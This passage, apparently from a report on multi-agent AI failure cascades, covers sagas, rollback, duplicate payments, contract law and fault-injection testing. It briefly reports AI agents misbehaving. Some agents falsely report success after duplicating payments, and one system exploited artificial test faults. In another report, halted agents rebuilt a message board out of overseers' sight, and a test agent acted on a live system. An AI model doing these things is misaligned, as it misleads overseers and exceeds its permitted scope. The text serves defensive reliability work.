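*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all, survives failures and leaves the data correct. If something goes wrong before the transaction is final, the database can discard it because nobody outside has relied on it yet.

This doesn't work for what Gray called real actions. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he gave the examples of drilling a hole in metal, firing a missile and handing someone a dollar bill. The only way to get the dollar back is to ask for it, which is a new action, and the other person can refuse.

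Designers of rollback systems therefore treat messages to the outside world separately. Before sending one, the system must ensure that it will never need to return to a point before the message, either by saving a checkpoint or by completing its log. This takes time, but the delay would hardly matter for an agent that places one order a minute.

Saving a checkpoint before every order protects the retailer against a crash, but not against a mistake that someone discovers later, because the checkpoint from just before the first order would already contain the false forecast. A hold helps more against that kind of mistake.

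### How a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent can create new commitments. Suppose an agent pays a deposit and its server crashes before the agent has recorded the payment. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent finds no record of the payment and pays the deposit again.

Banks often catch such repeats by comparing reference numbers. Ordinary software would resend the request with the same number, so the bank would ignore the second one. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a restored language model writes the request again and may give it a different number. The bank then treats it as a new payment. The paper surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call took effect exactly once. Restoring old state can also bring back a single-use permission that the agent has already used.

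The record of an agent's external actions should sit outside the checkpoint, where a restore can't erase it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes AgentRewind, a system that returns an agent's context and files to an earlier point. When the agent repeats an external call, the system supplies the logged answer instead of making the call again.

An agent can also repeat a payment without any restore if it sends a request and gets no reply. Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets, with deliberately introduced network faults. The table shows how often the strongest models duplicated an action despite being told to do everything exactly once.

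| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was missing, these models checked for the charge, found it, and did not request it again. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so they sent another. Li proves that checking can't solve this without a known limit on how late a request may arrive. Until the late request arrives, the agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that always retries a lost request within an hour will therefore duplicate any request that takes longer than that to arrive and become visible to the check.

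The more reliable fix is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once. When every simulated service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, mostly because agents used the keys when they were available. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs completed the task with no duplicate.

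These results matter for recovery because cancellations, refunds and repayments are requests too. If the retailer's bank is slow to confirm a $90,000 repayment, an agent might send it twice. The company can't rely on the agent to notice the duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

### Sagas

The standard method for undoing a sequence of steps comes from a problem with slow database work. A long transaction can hold on to records that many shorter ones need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a series of small transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which becomes final by itself. Every step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step j fails, the system runs

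T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

For the traveller, T₁ books the flight, T₂ books the hotel, and T₃, which should book the car, fails. The system cancels the hotel first, then the flight. Either every step completes, or compensating steps amend what the completed steps did.

A compensating step can usually only amend what was done, because it rarely restores the exact earlier situation. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray said that decades of work on more ambitious schemes had met with little success. He said designers had come to accept what accountants told them at the start, that the best you can do is run a new transaction that reverses the old one's effects as far as possible. Accountants similarly correct a wrong entry by adding another.

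Sagas avoid the domino effect because compensating one step doesn't force any other process back to an earlier state. But other processes can see each step as soon as it finishes, and may act on it before the saga compensates. If the retailer's saga covered only the purchasing agent, it would cancel the six orders but leave $66,000 of freight and promotion in place. The saga has to include every action the orders triggered. The retailer can find those actions from its map of what each agent reacts to.

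### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to teams of AI agents. In its travel example, a language model drafts an itinerary, the user approves it, and the software turns it into a saga in which every booking has a matching cancellation. The software records the bookings, the steps taken and the reasons for them, and the dependencies between steps. When a step fails, the software uses these dependencies to work out what to cancel and replans only the affected part of the trip. Separate checking agents, each with a short context, look for broken constraints.

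Their experiments, from March 2025, show why a separate record is useful. In one, several friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan contradicted what had already happened. It had one friend, Pat, set off for the airport at 1:05, although under the original plan Pat had arrived there at 12:40. In another, a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner, and Claude 3.7's new plan left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home, which the instructions forbade.

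A model that forgets what has already happened is likely to have trouble undoing it. But the experiments used planning puzzles with no real bookings or cancellation fees, and Chang and Geng discuss individual plans without giving success rates over repeated runs. The models tested are also old. The experiments support keeping a log, but they are weaker evidence of how well SagaLLM compensates for completed actions.

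### STRATUS

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud computing systems, where software can reverse many actions exactly. As Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe it, one agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. Only one of them may change the system at a time. The software scores the system's condition as

μ = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

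where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w reflect how much each matters. The repair agent records the starting state and runs up to 20 commands. If μ is no higher at the end than at the start, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, beginning with the most recent.

In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises μ from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the repair stands. In another, a bad software version raises μ from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier version and μ returns to 15. If undoing always works, every attempt ends at or below its starting score, so no series of attempts can leave the system worse than it began. To make undoing likely to work, STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo or replaces it with one that does, such as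 moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undoing | 3 |
| Repeated attempts, undoing each failure | 9 |

Retrying without undoing helped with only one more problem, because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff spread the fault to seven healthy servers when they tried to repair it. STRATUS solved half of a second set of 18 problems. In eight of the problems, however, it took advantage of the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the affected software, and Chen and colleagues admit this might not work in reality. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study, grades the evidence for STRATUS lower than that for several agent systems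 that companies already use to run their cloud services.

The retailer could adopt the rule that every action needs an undo, but the score would be harder to copy because a broken cloud service produces alerts within minutes, while the retailer's score might not get worse until after the suppliers had delivered. STRATUS's guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair, so a supplier who received an order and a cancellation five minutes apart would still have seen both.

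### Robust Agent Compensation

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) adds a log and a recovery program to an existing agent without changing the agent's own code. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, presented it in May 2026. The software records each tool call before it runs and records the result afterwards. If a call fails, RAC goes through these steps:

1. It retries, if the error looks temporary.
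2. It asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it reads the log backwards and compensates every completed action.
4. It adds a summary of what it did to the agent's context, so that the agent knows the flight no longer exists.

For the third step, RAC needs a record that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight" and requires the booking's confirmation number. The developer can supply such records, or the tool's maker can include them in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC queries a language model.

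RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded at least 97% of the time on routine customer-service tasks. Perera and colleagues then wrote three harder tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each task three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent prompted to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
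| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is closest to the retailer's problem, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed the task in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems confidently. The SagaLLM results are also uncertain, because Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published code to work, received no reply from its authors and repaired it themselves.

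A serious gap in RAC is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which can't be undone but rarely needs to be. But an email to a customer can't be undone either, and RAC would treat it as harmless. STRATUS instead refuses actions that can't be undone. The retailer could avoid both problems by labelling tools in advance with the reversibility classes it already uses for holds, so that "no undo needed" and "no undo possible" are recorded separately.

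### Whether a model should choose the compensating action

SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating actions and the details they need. This suits agents with unpredictable steps, since developers can't write recovery code for every possible path. A model might also find a good solution that developers didn't plan for, such as accepting store credit from a hotel that won't give refunds.

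Perera and colleagues argue that companies can't depend on a model to undo commitments. A failure adds errors and retries to the model's context, which makes another mistake more likely just when it would do the most harm. They ran SagaLLM on the permanent breakdown task without the usual limits. It replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a real business, each one might have been a cancellation with a fee. Compensating actions should count against a shared budget like any other actions.

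Their tests don't settle the argument, because RAC also asked a model to pick the compensating actions in most runs. In the two breakdown tasks, the version with pairs written by hand and the version that used a model both succeeded in all three runs. They have better support for their claim that ordinary software should keep the log and control the sequence. STRATUS also works this way, with an undo agent that goes through its list mechanically, although Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a model chooses which actions to undo.

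A company can get much of the flexibility at less risk by having the model propose a compensating action when the company connects a new tool. A person checks the original action and its compensating action once, tests them, and adds them to an approved list, which the software follows after a fault. For cases that aren't on the list, such as a supplier who offers a partial refund, the model can draft a reply for a person to send.

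### What the retailer gets back

Suppose that at minute 45, four of the retailer's suppliers still allow free cancellation, and the other two charge 25%. The haulier charges half the price of each booking to cancel it, and the marketing agent's promotion is non-refundable.

| Commitment | Amount | Cancellation fee | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four orders | $160,000 | None | $160,000 | $0 |
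| Two orders | $80,000 | 25% | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Three freight bookings | $54,000 | 50% | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Promotion | $12,000 | 100% | $0 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$306,000** | | **$247,000** | **$59,000** |

The retailer loses $59,000, or 19% of what its agents committed. Freight accounts for less than a fifth of the amount committed but nearly half of the loss, which is a reason to choose freight if the retailer can hold only one kind of action. A 35-minute hold would have prevented all three freight bookings and the promotion they triggered, cutting the loss to $20,000.

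The sequence of cancellations matters too. A plain saga would reverse the agents' actions from last to first, so it would cancel the promotion, then the freight, and then try to repay the $90,000 of credit that the treasury agent drew at minute 8. But the suppliers hold that money as a $15,000 deposit on each order and will return it only after the retailer cancels the orders. Unless the retailer has another $90,000 to spare, the repayment fails. In RAC's published procedure, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report. All six orders would then remain in place while their free cancellation periods ran out.

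The retailer should instead work in this order:

1. Correct the forecast while the agents remain stopped. In a plain saga this would come last, but if the purchasing agent restarted with the old forecast, it would see the cancelled stock as missing and order it again.
2. Cancel the four free orders, starting with whichever deadline comes first.
3. Cancel the other two orders and the freight.
4. Collect the deposits and repay the credit.

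The four free cancellations return $60,000 in deposits. The other two suppliers each keep a $10,000 fee and return $5,000, so the retailer gets back $70,000 in all. It has to find the remaining $20,000 elsewhere to repay the credit, and it pays interest until the refunds arrive. To automate this, someone has to record how the cancellations depend on each other, because the order of the agents' actions doesn't show those dependencies.

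Cancelling everything may not be the best choice either. The correct forecast was 500 units, and each order was for 1,000. If the retailer cancels everything, it loses $59,000 and then spends $20,000 on 500 units and $18,000 on a new freight booking, for a total of $97,000. If it keeps one freight booking and one of the two orders that carry a fee, it loses $40,000 and pays $58,000 for goods and transport, for a total of $98,000. It gets twice as much stock for an extra $1,000. A buyer who knows the product would probably see this option, but a program designed to restore the earlier situation would miss it.

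### When the other side has to agree

The suppliers' cancellation terms matter because the orders are probably binding, even though no one at the retailer saw them. In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers any program that acts without a person's review.

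Section 10 deals with errors, but it gives the retailer little help. It lets an individual escape the effects of a mistake made in dealing with another party's program if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from what they received. This rule could help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but not a company whose own program ordered too much.

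Another part of section 10 is more useful to businesses that plan ahead. Two parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one follows it, and the other would have caught the error by doing the same, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of the faulty record. For example, the retailer and a supplier could agree that the supplier will query any order more than three times the usual size. However, the section covers changes and errors in records sent between the parties, so it might not cover an order that correctly states what the purchasing agent meant to buy but was based on a wrong forecast. The contract and the ordinary law of mistake would then apply.

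The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* shows how a court applied the law of mistake to automated trades that resulted from something very like a cascade. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update part of its system after a password change. The program that posted Quoine's own offers lost its outside price data and stopped, leaving few offers on the market. Another program then calculated that some customers' loans no longer had enough backing and began buying ether, a cryptocurrency, to close their positions. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its software to quote a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few offers to go by. Quoine's program bought ether at that price, which was about 250 times the going rate.

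Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing the exchange's terms, which made completed orders irreversible. In February 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled by a majority that Quoine had broken the contract, and rejected its defence of mistake. Because the programs did only what their programmers had written, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed between writing the software and the trades. The programmer had not set the fallback price to exploit other people's mistakes. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

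The majority's test is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer decides in advance how it will respond to a strange order. Suppose a supplier's agent writes in its log that an order twelve times the usual size looks like a mistake, and then accepts it. A court would have to decide whether the supplier knew of the mistake. *Quoine* doesn't answer that question, and it doesn't bind courts outside Singapore. The clearer lesson for a company that runs a platform is to include a power to cancel mistaken trades in its terms beforehand. US exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because their rules already provided for clearly erroneous prices, but Quoine's terms gave it no such power.

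### When no single organisation controls the agents

If the freight agent belongs to the haulier, the retailer can only ask for a cancellation. By then the haulier's agent may have reserved drivers and warehouse space with other firms, whose own agents may have acted on those reservations. Each firm has to decide in turn whether to cancel, and may charge a fee. Any firm can refuse, which stops the chain of cancellations and leaves the firm that asked to bear the cost.

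The methods that prevent the domino effect inside a company mostly don't work between companies. Coordinated checkpoints would require competitors to pause their systems together, and a shared log would reveal prices and customers. The firms can share less, such as the identifier of the event behind each action. The retailer could then tell the haulier that every action with a given identifier came from a false forecast, without either side showing the other its records.

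A platform with common rules could require its members to provide a cancellation function for every booking function, accept idempotency keys on all requests, and publish their cancellation periods and fees in machine-readable form. The retailer's harness could then work out what an order would cost to undo before placing it. On the open internet, the retailer has only the law and its contract with each supplier to rely on, so it may be wise to give its agents a lower limit there.

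Other companies' agents may also react to a cancellation. A supplier's sales agent might offer a 15% discount for keeping the order, and the retailer's purchasing agent might accept if someone has already restarted it. The retailer should send such replies to a person until every cancellation is confirmed.

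## Testing the safeguards before relying on them

On paper, the retailer now has a shared budget, holds on its orders, a way to stop its agents and a plan for cancelling what they buy. Knight Capital also had an account limit, but nobody had connected it to the order router. A company can find such gaps beforehand by giving copies of its agents a false forecast and seeing what they buy.

### Running a fault through a copy

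*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. To plant them deliberately, the retailer could work in this order:

1. Build a copy of all five agents with the same models, instructions, harness and ledger. Replace the suppliers, bank, haulier and advertising site with simulated services that accept orders, charge cancellation fees and sometimes reply late.
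2. Run the copy several times on correct data and record what the agents buy.
3. Switch off the safeguards, insert one fault and confirm that it starts a cascade.
4. Switch the safeguards on, insert the same fault and let the chain run until nothing more happens.
5. Reset the copy and move on to the next fault.

The clean runs in step 2 provide a baseline, as clean runs do in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. The agents would order $20,000 of goods even with a correct forecast, so the retailer shouldn't count that amount as damage. Step 3 matters because a fault that the purchasing agent ignores doesn't test the ledger.

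The test copy needs its own login credentials and must not be able to reach real suppliers. Otherwise, an agent in the test environment could act on the live system, as the one at PocketOS did.

The retailer can also test the harness without running any models. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) freezes the actions a model proposes, then introduces faults and checks the effects on the target system. The retailer could record the six orders once and replay them against the ledger thousands of times, crashing the server at different moments. This takes little compute, but it can't show how an agent responds when the ledger rejects an order.

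For each full run, the retailer should record at least four things.

| Measure | Where to look | Original cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Number and value of commitments | Simulated suppliers' records | 10, worth $306,000 |
| Time to detection | Alert log | 20 minutes |
| Time until every agent has stopped | Harness log and work queues | 45 minutes |
| Amount unrecovered after cancellations | Simulated bank account | $59,000 |

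It also helps to count faulty actions that took effect before the alert separately from those that could still be stopped. In a smart-home test in *Airlock*, 7 faulty lamp commands had typically taken effect before a late alert, and 13 more were still preventable. *Airlock*'s software blocked all the preventable ones. A score based only on preventable actions would be misleading for the retailer, whose agents had committed everything by minute 20. Any safeguard that acted on the alert would have scored perfectly because there was nothing left to prevent.

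The retailer should also count the legitimate work that a safeguard blocks. Blocking every device command protected the lamp too, but it stopped an unrelated automation agent that was working correctly.

### Choosing faults that could really happen

A forecast of "6,0x0 units" mostly tests whether the software rejects bad formatting. A more useful fault has the right format and a believable value. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves once someone has checked its work, planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with two digits swapped. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered details such as a return date, or made a tool report success when it had changed nothing. For the retailer, suitable faults might include these:

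| Fault | Where to insert it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Units mistaken for cases | Forecast | Alarm for sudden jumps, shared budget |
| Demand overstated by 30% | Forecast | Whether anything catches a modest error |
| Last year's sales under this year's date | Sales file | Comparison with outside records |
| Order accepted, but the reply is lost | Supplier's response | Protection against duplicate orders |
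| Spending limit lowered during a hold | Harness | Second check before the order goes out |

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers create faults by altering a correct output from a clean run, using the MAST catalogue of failures to cover different types, or replay failures from earlier trials. It also warns that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. The retailer should therefore insert the same false figure at several points in the chain, since the freight agent may trust an order more than the forecast behind it.

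*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into messages between agents, calls to the model and calls to other software. It saves matching records of runs with and without the faults, but users still have to compare them by hand.

Tests should include wrong decisions as well as bad data, because the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied most often began with a wrong decision. Testers can imitate wrong decisions by replacing an agent's decision, or by rewriting its role as Huang and colleagues did.

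They should also record whether the agent saw evidence against false information before acting on it. He and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent relied on a planted falsehood and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the falsehood in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, the agent acted before seeing the evidence, so requiring it to check first might help more than using a model that is better at noticing contradictions.

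### What a clean result is worth

The retailer has to decide in advance what counts as an escape. It might count any run in which the fault leads to more than $35,000 of commitments or an agent takes an outside action after the stop.

If each trial has a probability p of an escape, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest escape rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

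p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without an escape | Escape rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how often faults occur. At that rate, a company with two seed faults a year would expect an escape about once every 17 years, while one with 200 would expect six a year.

The trials have to be independent. If the retailer runs ten faults ten times each, and all ten runs of each fault always end the same way, it has done only 10 independent trials, and an escape rate of 26% is still possible. Testing 300 different faults therefore gives much better evidence than repeating the units-and-cases error 300 times.

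One escape in 100 trials raises the upper limit to 4.7%. After repairing the weakness, the retailer needs to test with new faults, because passing the old set may show only that it fixed the cases it already knew about.

Three hundred two-hour runs take 600 hours, or 30 hours if 20 copies run at once. Speeding up the simulated clock would distort the results because the models wouldn't answer any faster. The duty manager can't attend all 300 runs, so most runs will have to use response times measured in separate drills.

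### Testing the people who approve actions

Reviewers need testing at their normal workload because, as Turan argues, fatigue can lead them to approve bad requests. The retailer could add one false order a week to the approval queue at an unpredictable time. Staff should know that such tests take place but not which requests are false. If someone approves a false order, the harness must discard it before it reaches a supplier or any other agent reacts to it.

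Planted errors can test whether reviewers are still careful, which approval records alone can't show. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their experience to 42.4% in the latest, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved. Reviewers' responses to planted errors can distinguish between these explanations because the right answer is already known.

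The retailer should also record what reviewers looked at. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it was allowed no lookups of the original figures, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but a manager who never opens the sales file is unlikely to notice that someone has misread it.

Reviewers can look better than they are if errors are planted too often or just after a real incident, when people are unusually alert. A reviewer who rejects everything also catches every error, so the retailer has to count how many sound orders reviewers reject as well. Even if reviewers catch all 20 of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, and planting 20 errors at one a week takes about five months.

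### Rehearsing a stop

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) already requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, an ability it calls "kill functionality". Each firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for every order. It must test its algorithms away from live trading before using them, and again after substantial updates.

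Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person switches it back on.

Once a year, firms must also check that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. AI agents need a similar test because stop commands may be slowest when they are most urgent. *Airlock*'s designers planned for these commands to take 0.4 seconds, but at the busiest site, at worst, one in a hundred took about 2.3 seconds or longer.

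These duties still apply. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, repeats the requirement to test at double volume, and the UK's version of the regulation still contained it in June 2026. The non-binding briefing advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a model or change the kill switch, alert thresholds or outside suppliers. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. The retailer would have good reason to repeat the tests when it gets a new version of the model behind its purchasing agent.

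The rules don't apply to retailers or specify a number of trials. The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it wouldn't have reversed the trades Knight had already made.

In its own drill, the retailer could insert a fault in the copy without warning the manager on duty, then separately time how long it takes to detect the fault, reach the manager, decide what to do and stop the agents. At least one drill should take place at 3 a.m. The retailer should also block all outside actions by the live agents for a few minutes during a quiet period and check the suppliers' records afterwards, because the stop button might be connected to the order system in the copy but not in the live version.

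The drill should continue after the agents stop. *Airlock* recounts how OpenAI halted an experiment in July 2026 after supposedly isolated agents had turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

### Rehearsing the cancellations

A cancellation drill can start from the ten commitments in the copy. One simulated supplier refuses to cancel, another never replies, and a free cancellation period runs out while staff are working. The retailer then compares the money it gets back with its estimated loss of $59,000.

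*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their own errors, has six questions that would suit this drill. They cover whether the wrong entries are correct again, whether the agent explained the error before fixing it, and whether the user agreed to the fix. They also cover whether the agent finished the original request or admitted that it hadn't, whether its account matches the records, and whether it changed anything else without permission. Two people and an AI model gave identical answers for all ten cases they judged, which suggests the questions are clear, though ten is a small sample.

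Simulated suppliers follow the terms the retailer has given them, so the retailer should also place a small real order with each main supplier and cancel it through the channel the retailer's agents use. For example, someone who had practised deleting things only on Railway's website would have expected an undo option, but deletions by agents didn't have one at the time.

### What published benchmarks cover

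Several 2026 benchmarks cover parts of this procedure. According to *StarHarness* (2026), AutomationBench has 100 finance workflows across 47 simulated business applications and scores the state the agents leave those applications in. EntCollabBench, from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), is closer to the retailer's organisation, with 11 agents in six departments, separate permissions and approval decisions, but it leaves out informal communication and much of the mess in real records. Both benchmarks mainly measure whether agents complete their work, rather than how much they commit to after a planted fault.

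*From Local Errors to System Failures* plants faults among several agents, but it scores the agents' answers rather than their outside effects. A study by He and colleagues plants faults in tools that change stored records, but it tests only single agents. *Airlock*'s experiments come closest, because they count outside effects across several agents before and after an alert. They assume the alert, though, so they don't measure how long a person would need to notice the fault. Recovery is the largest gap. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that scored how well an agent's outside actions were reversed after its authority had lapsed.

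A company can reuse simulated services and faults from these benchmarks, but a good score on any of them isn't evidence about the company's own chain of agents.

### What the tests will miss

The 3% limit applies only to faults like the ones the retailer tried. If nobody thought to test a supplier changing its pack size from 12 to 10, 100 clean trials on other faults don't show how often that fault would escape. Past returns, write-offs and complaints are good sources of ideas for faults to test, as are people who know the business but didn't design the agents.

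Agents built on similar models can miss each other's errors, and a test that relies on a similar model can miss them too. If one model runs the agents, invents the faults and grades the results, it may leave out the errors it tends to overlook. Using another company's model for the test helps, but people should still write some of the faults and use the simulated suppliers' records to count the commitments.

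Other organisations' agents are harder to include in tests. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that audits of separate components overlook their combined effects, and that each company usually sees only the part of the chain it manages. A retailer can simulate a haulier's agent based on what it expects the agent to do, but the real agent may reserve warehouse space within seconds, and the haulier may replace the model overnight without telling anyone. Joint drills with the largest partners would reduce this uncertainty, but strangers on the open internet are unlikely to take part.

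For this reason, firms should start cautiously even after a good test result. The EU rules require firms to set limits on the number, price and value of orders before they deploy an algorithm. The retailer could begin with a shared budget it can afford to lose entirely, then raise it as it gains experience with the live system.

### A checklist for reviewers

Someone judging a deployment should ask for records that answer these questions, and keep the shared budget low where there are none:

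- Which agents react to which actions, including agents at other companies?
- What is the most that the whole group can commit before a person stops it on a bad night, and can the company afford to lose that much?
- Does the harness refuse actions beyond the shared budget, and can agents reach any supplier without going through it?
- Does each hold last long enough for a person to intervene, and which irreversible actions can go ahead without approval?
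- In the last live drill, how long did the stop take, and do outside records confirm that it worked?
- For each type of commitment, when did someone last cancel a real one, and what did it cost?
- How many different plausible faults has the company tried, how many escaped, and what escape rate do the results still allow?
- What share of planted errors do reviewers catch in an ordinary week?
- Which models, tools, suppliers or limits have changed since the tests?
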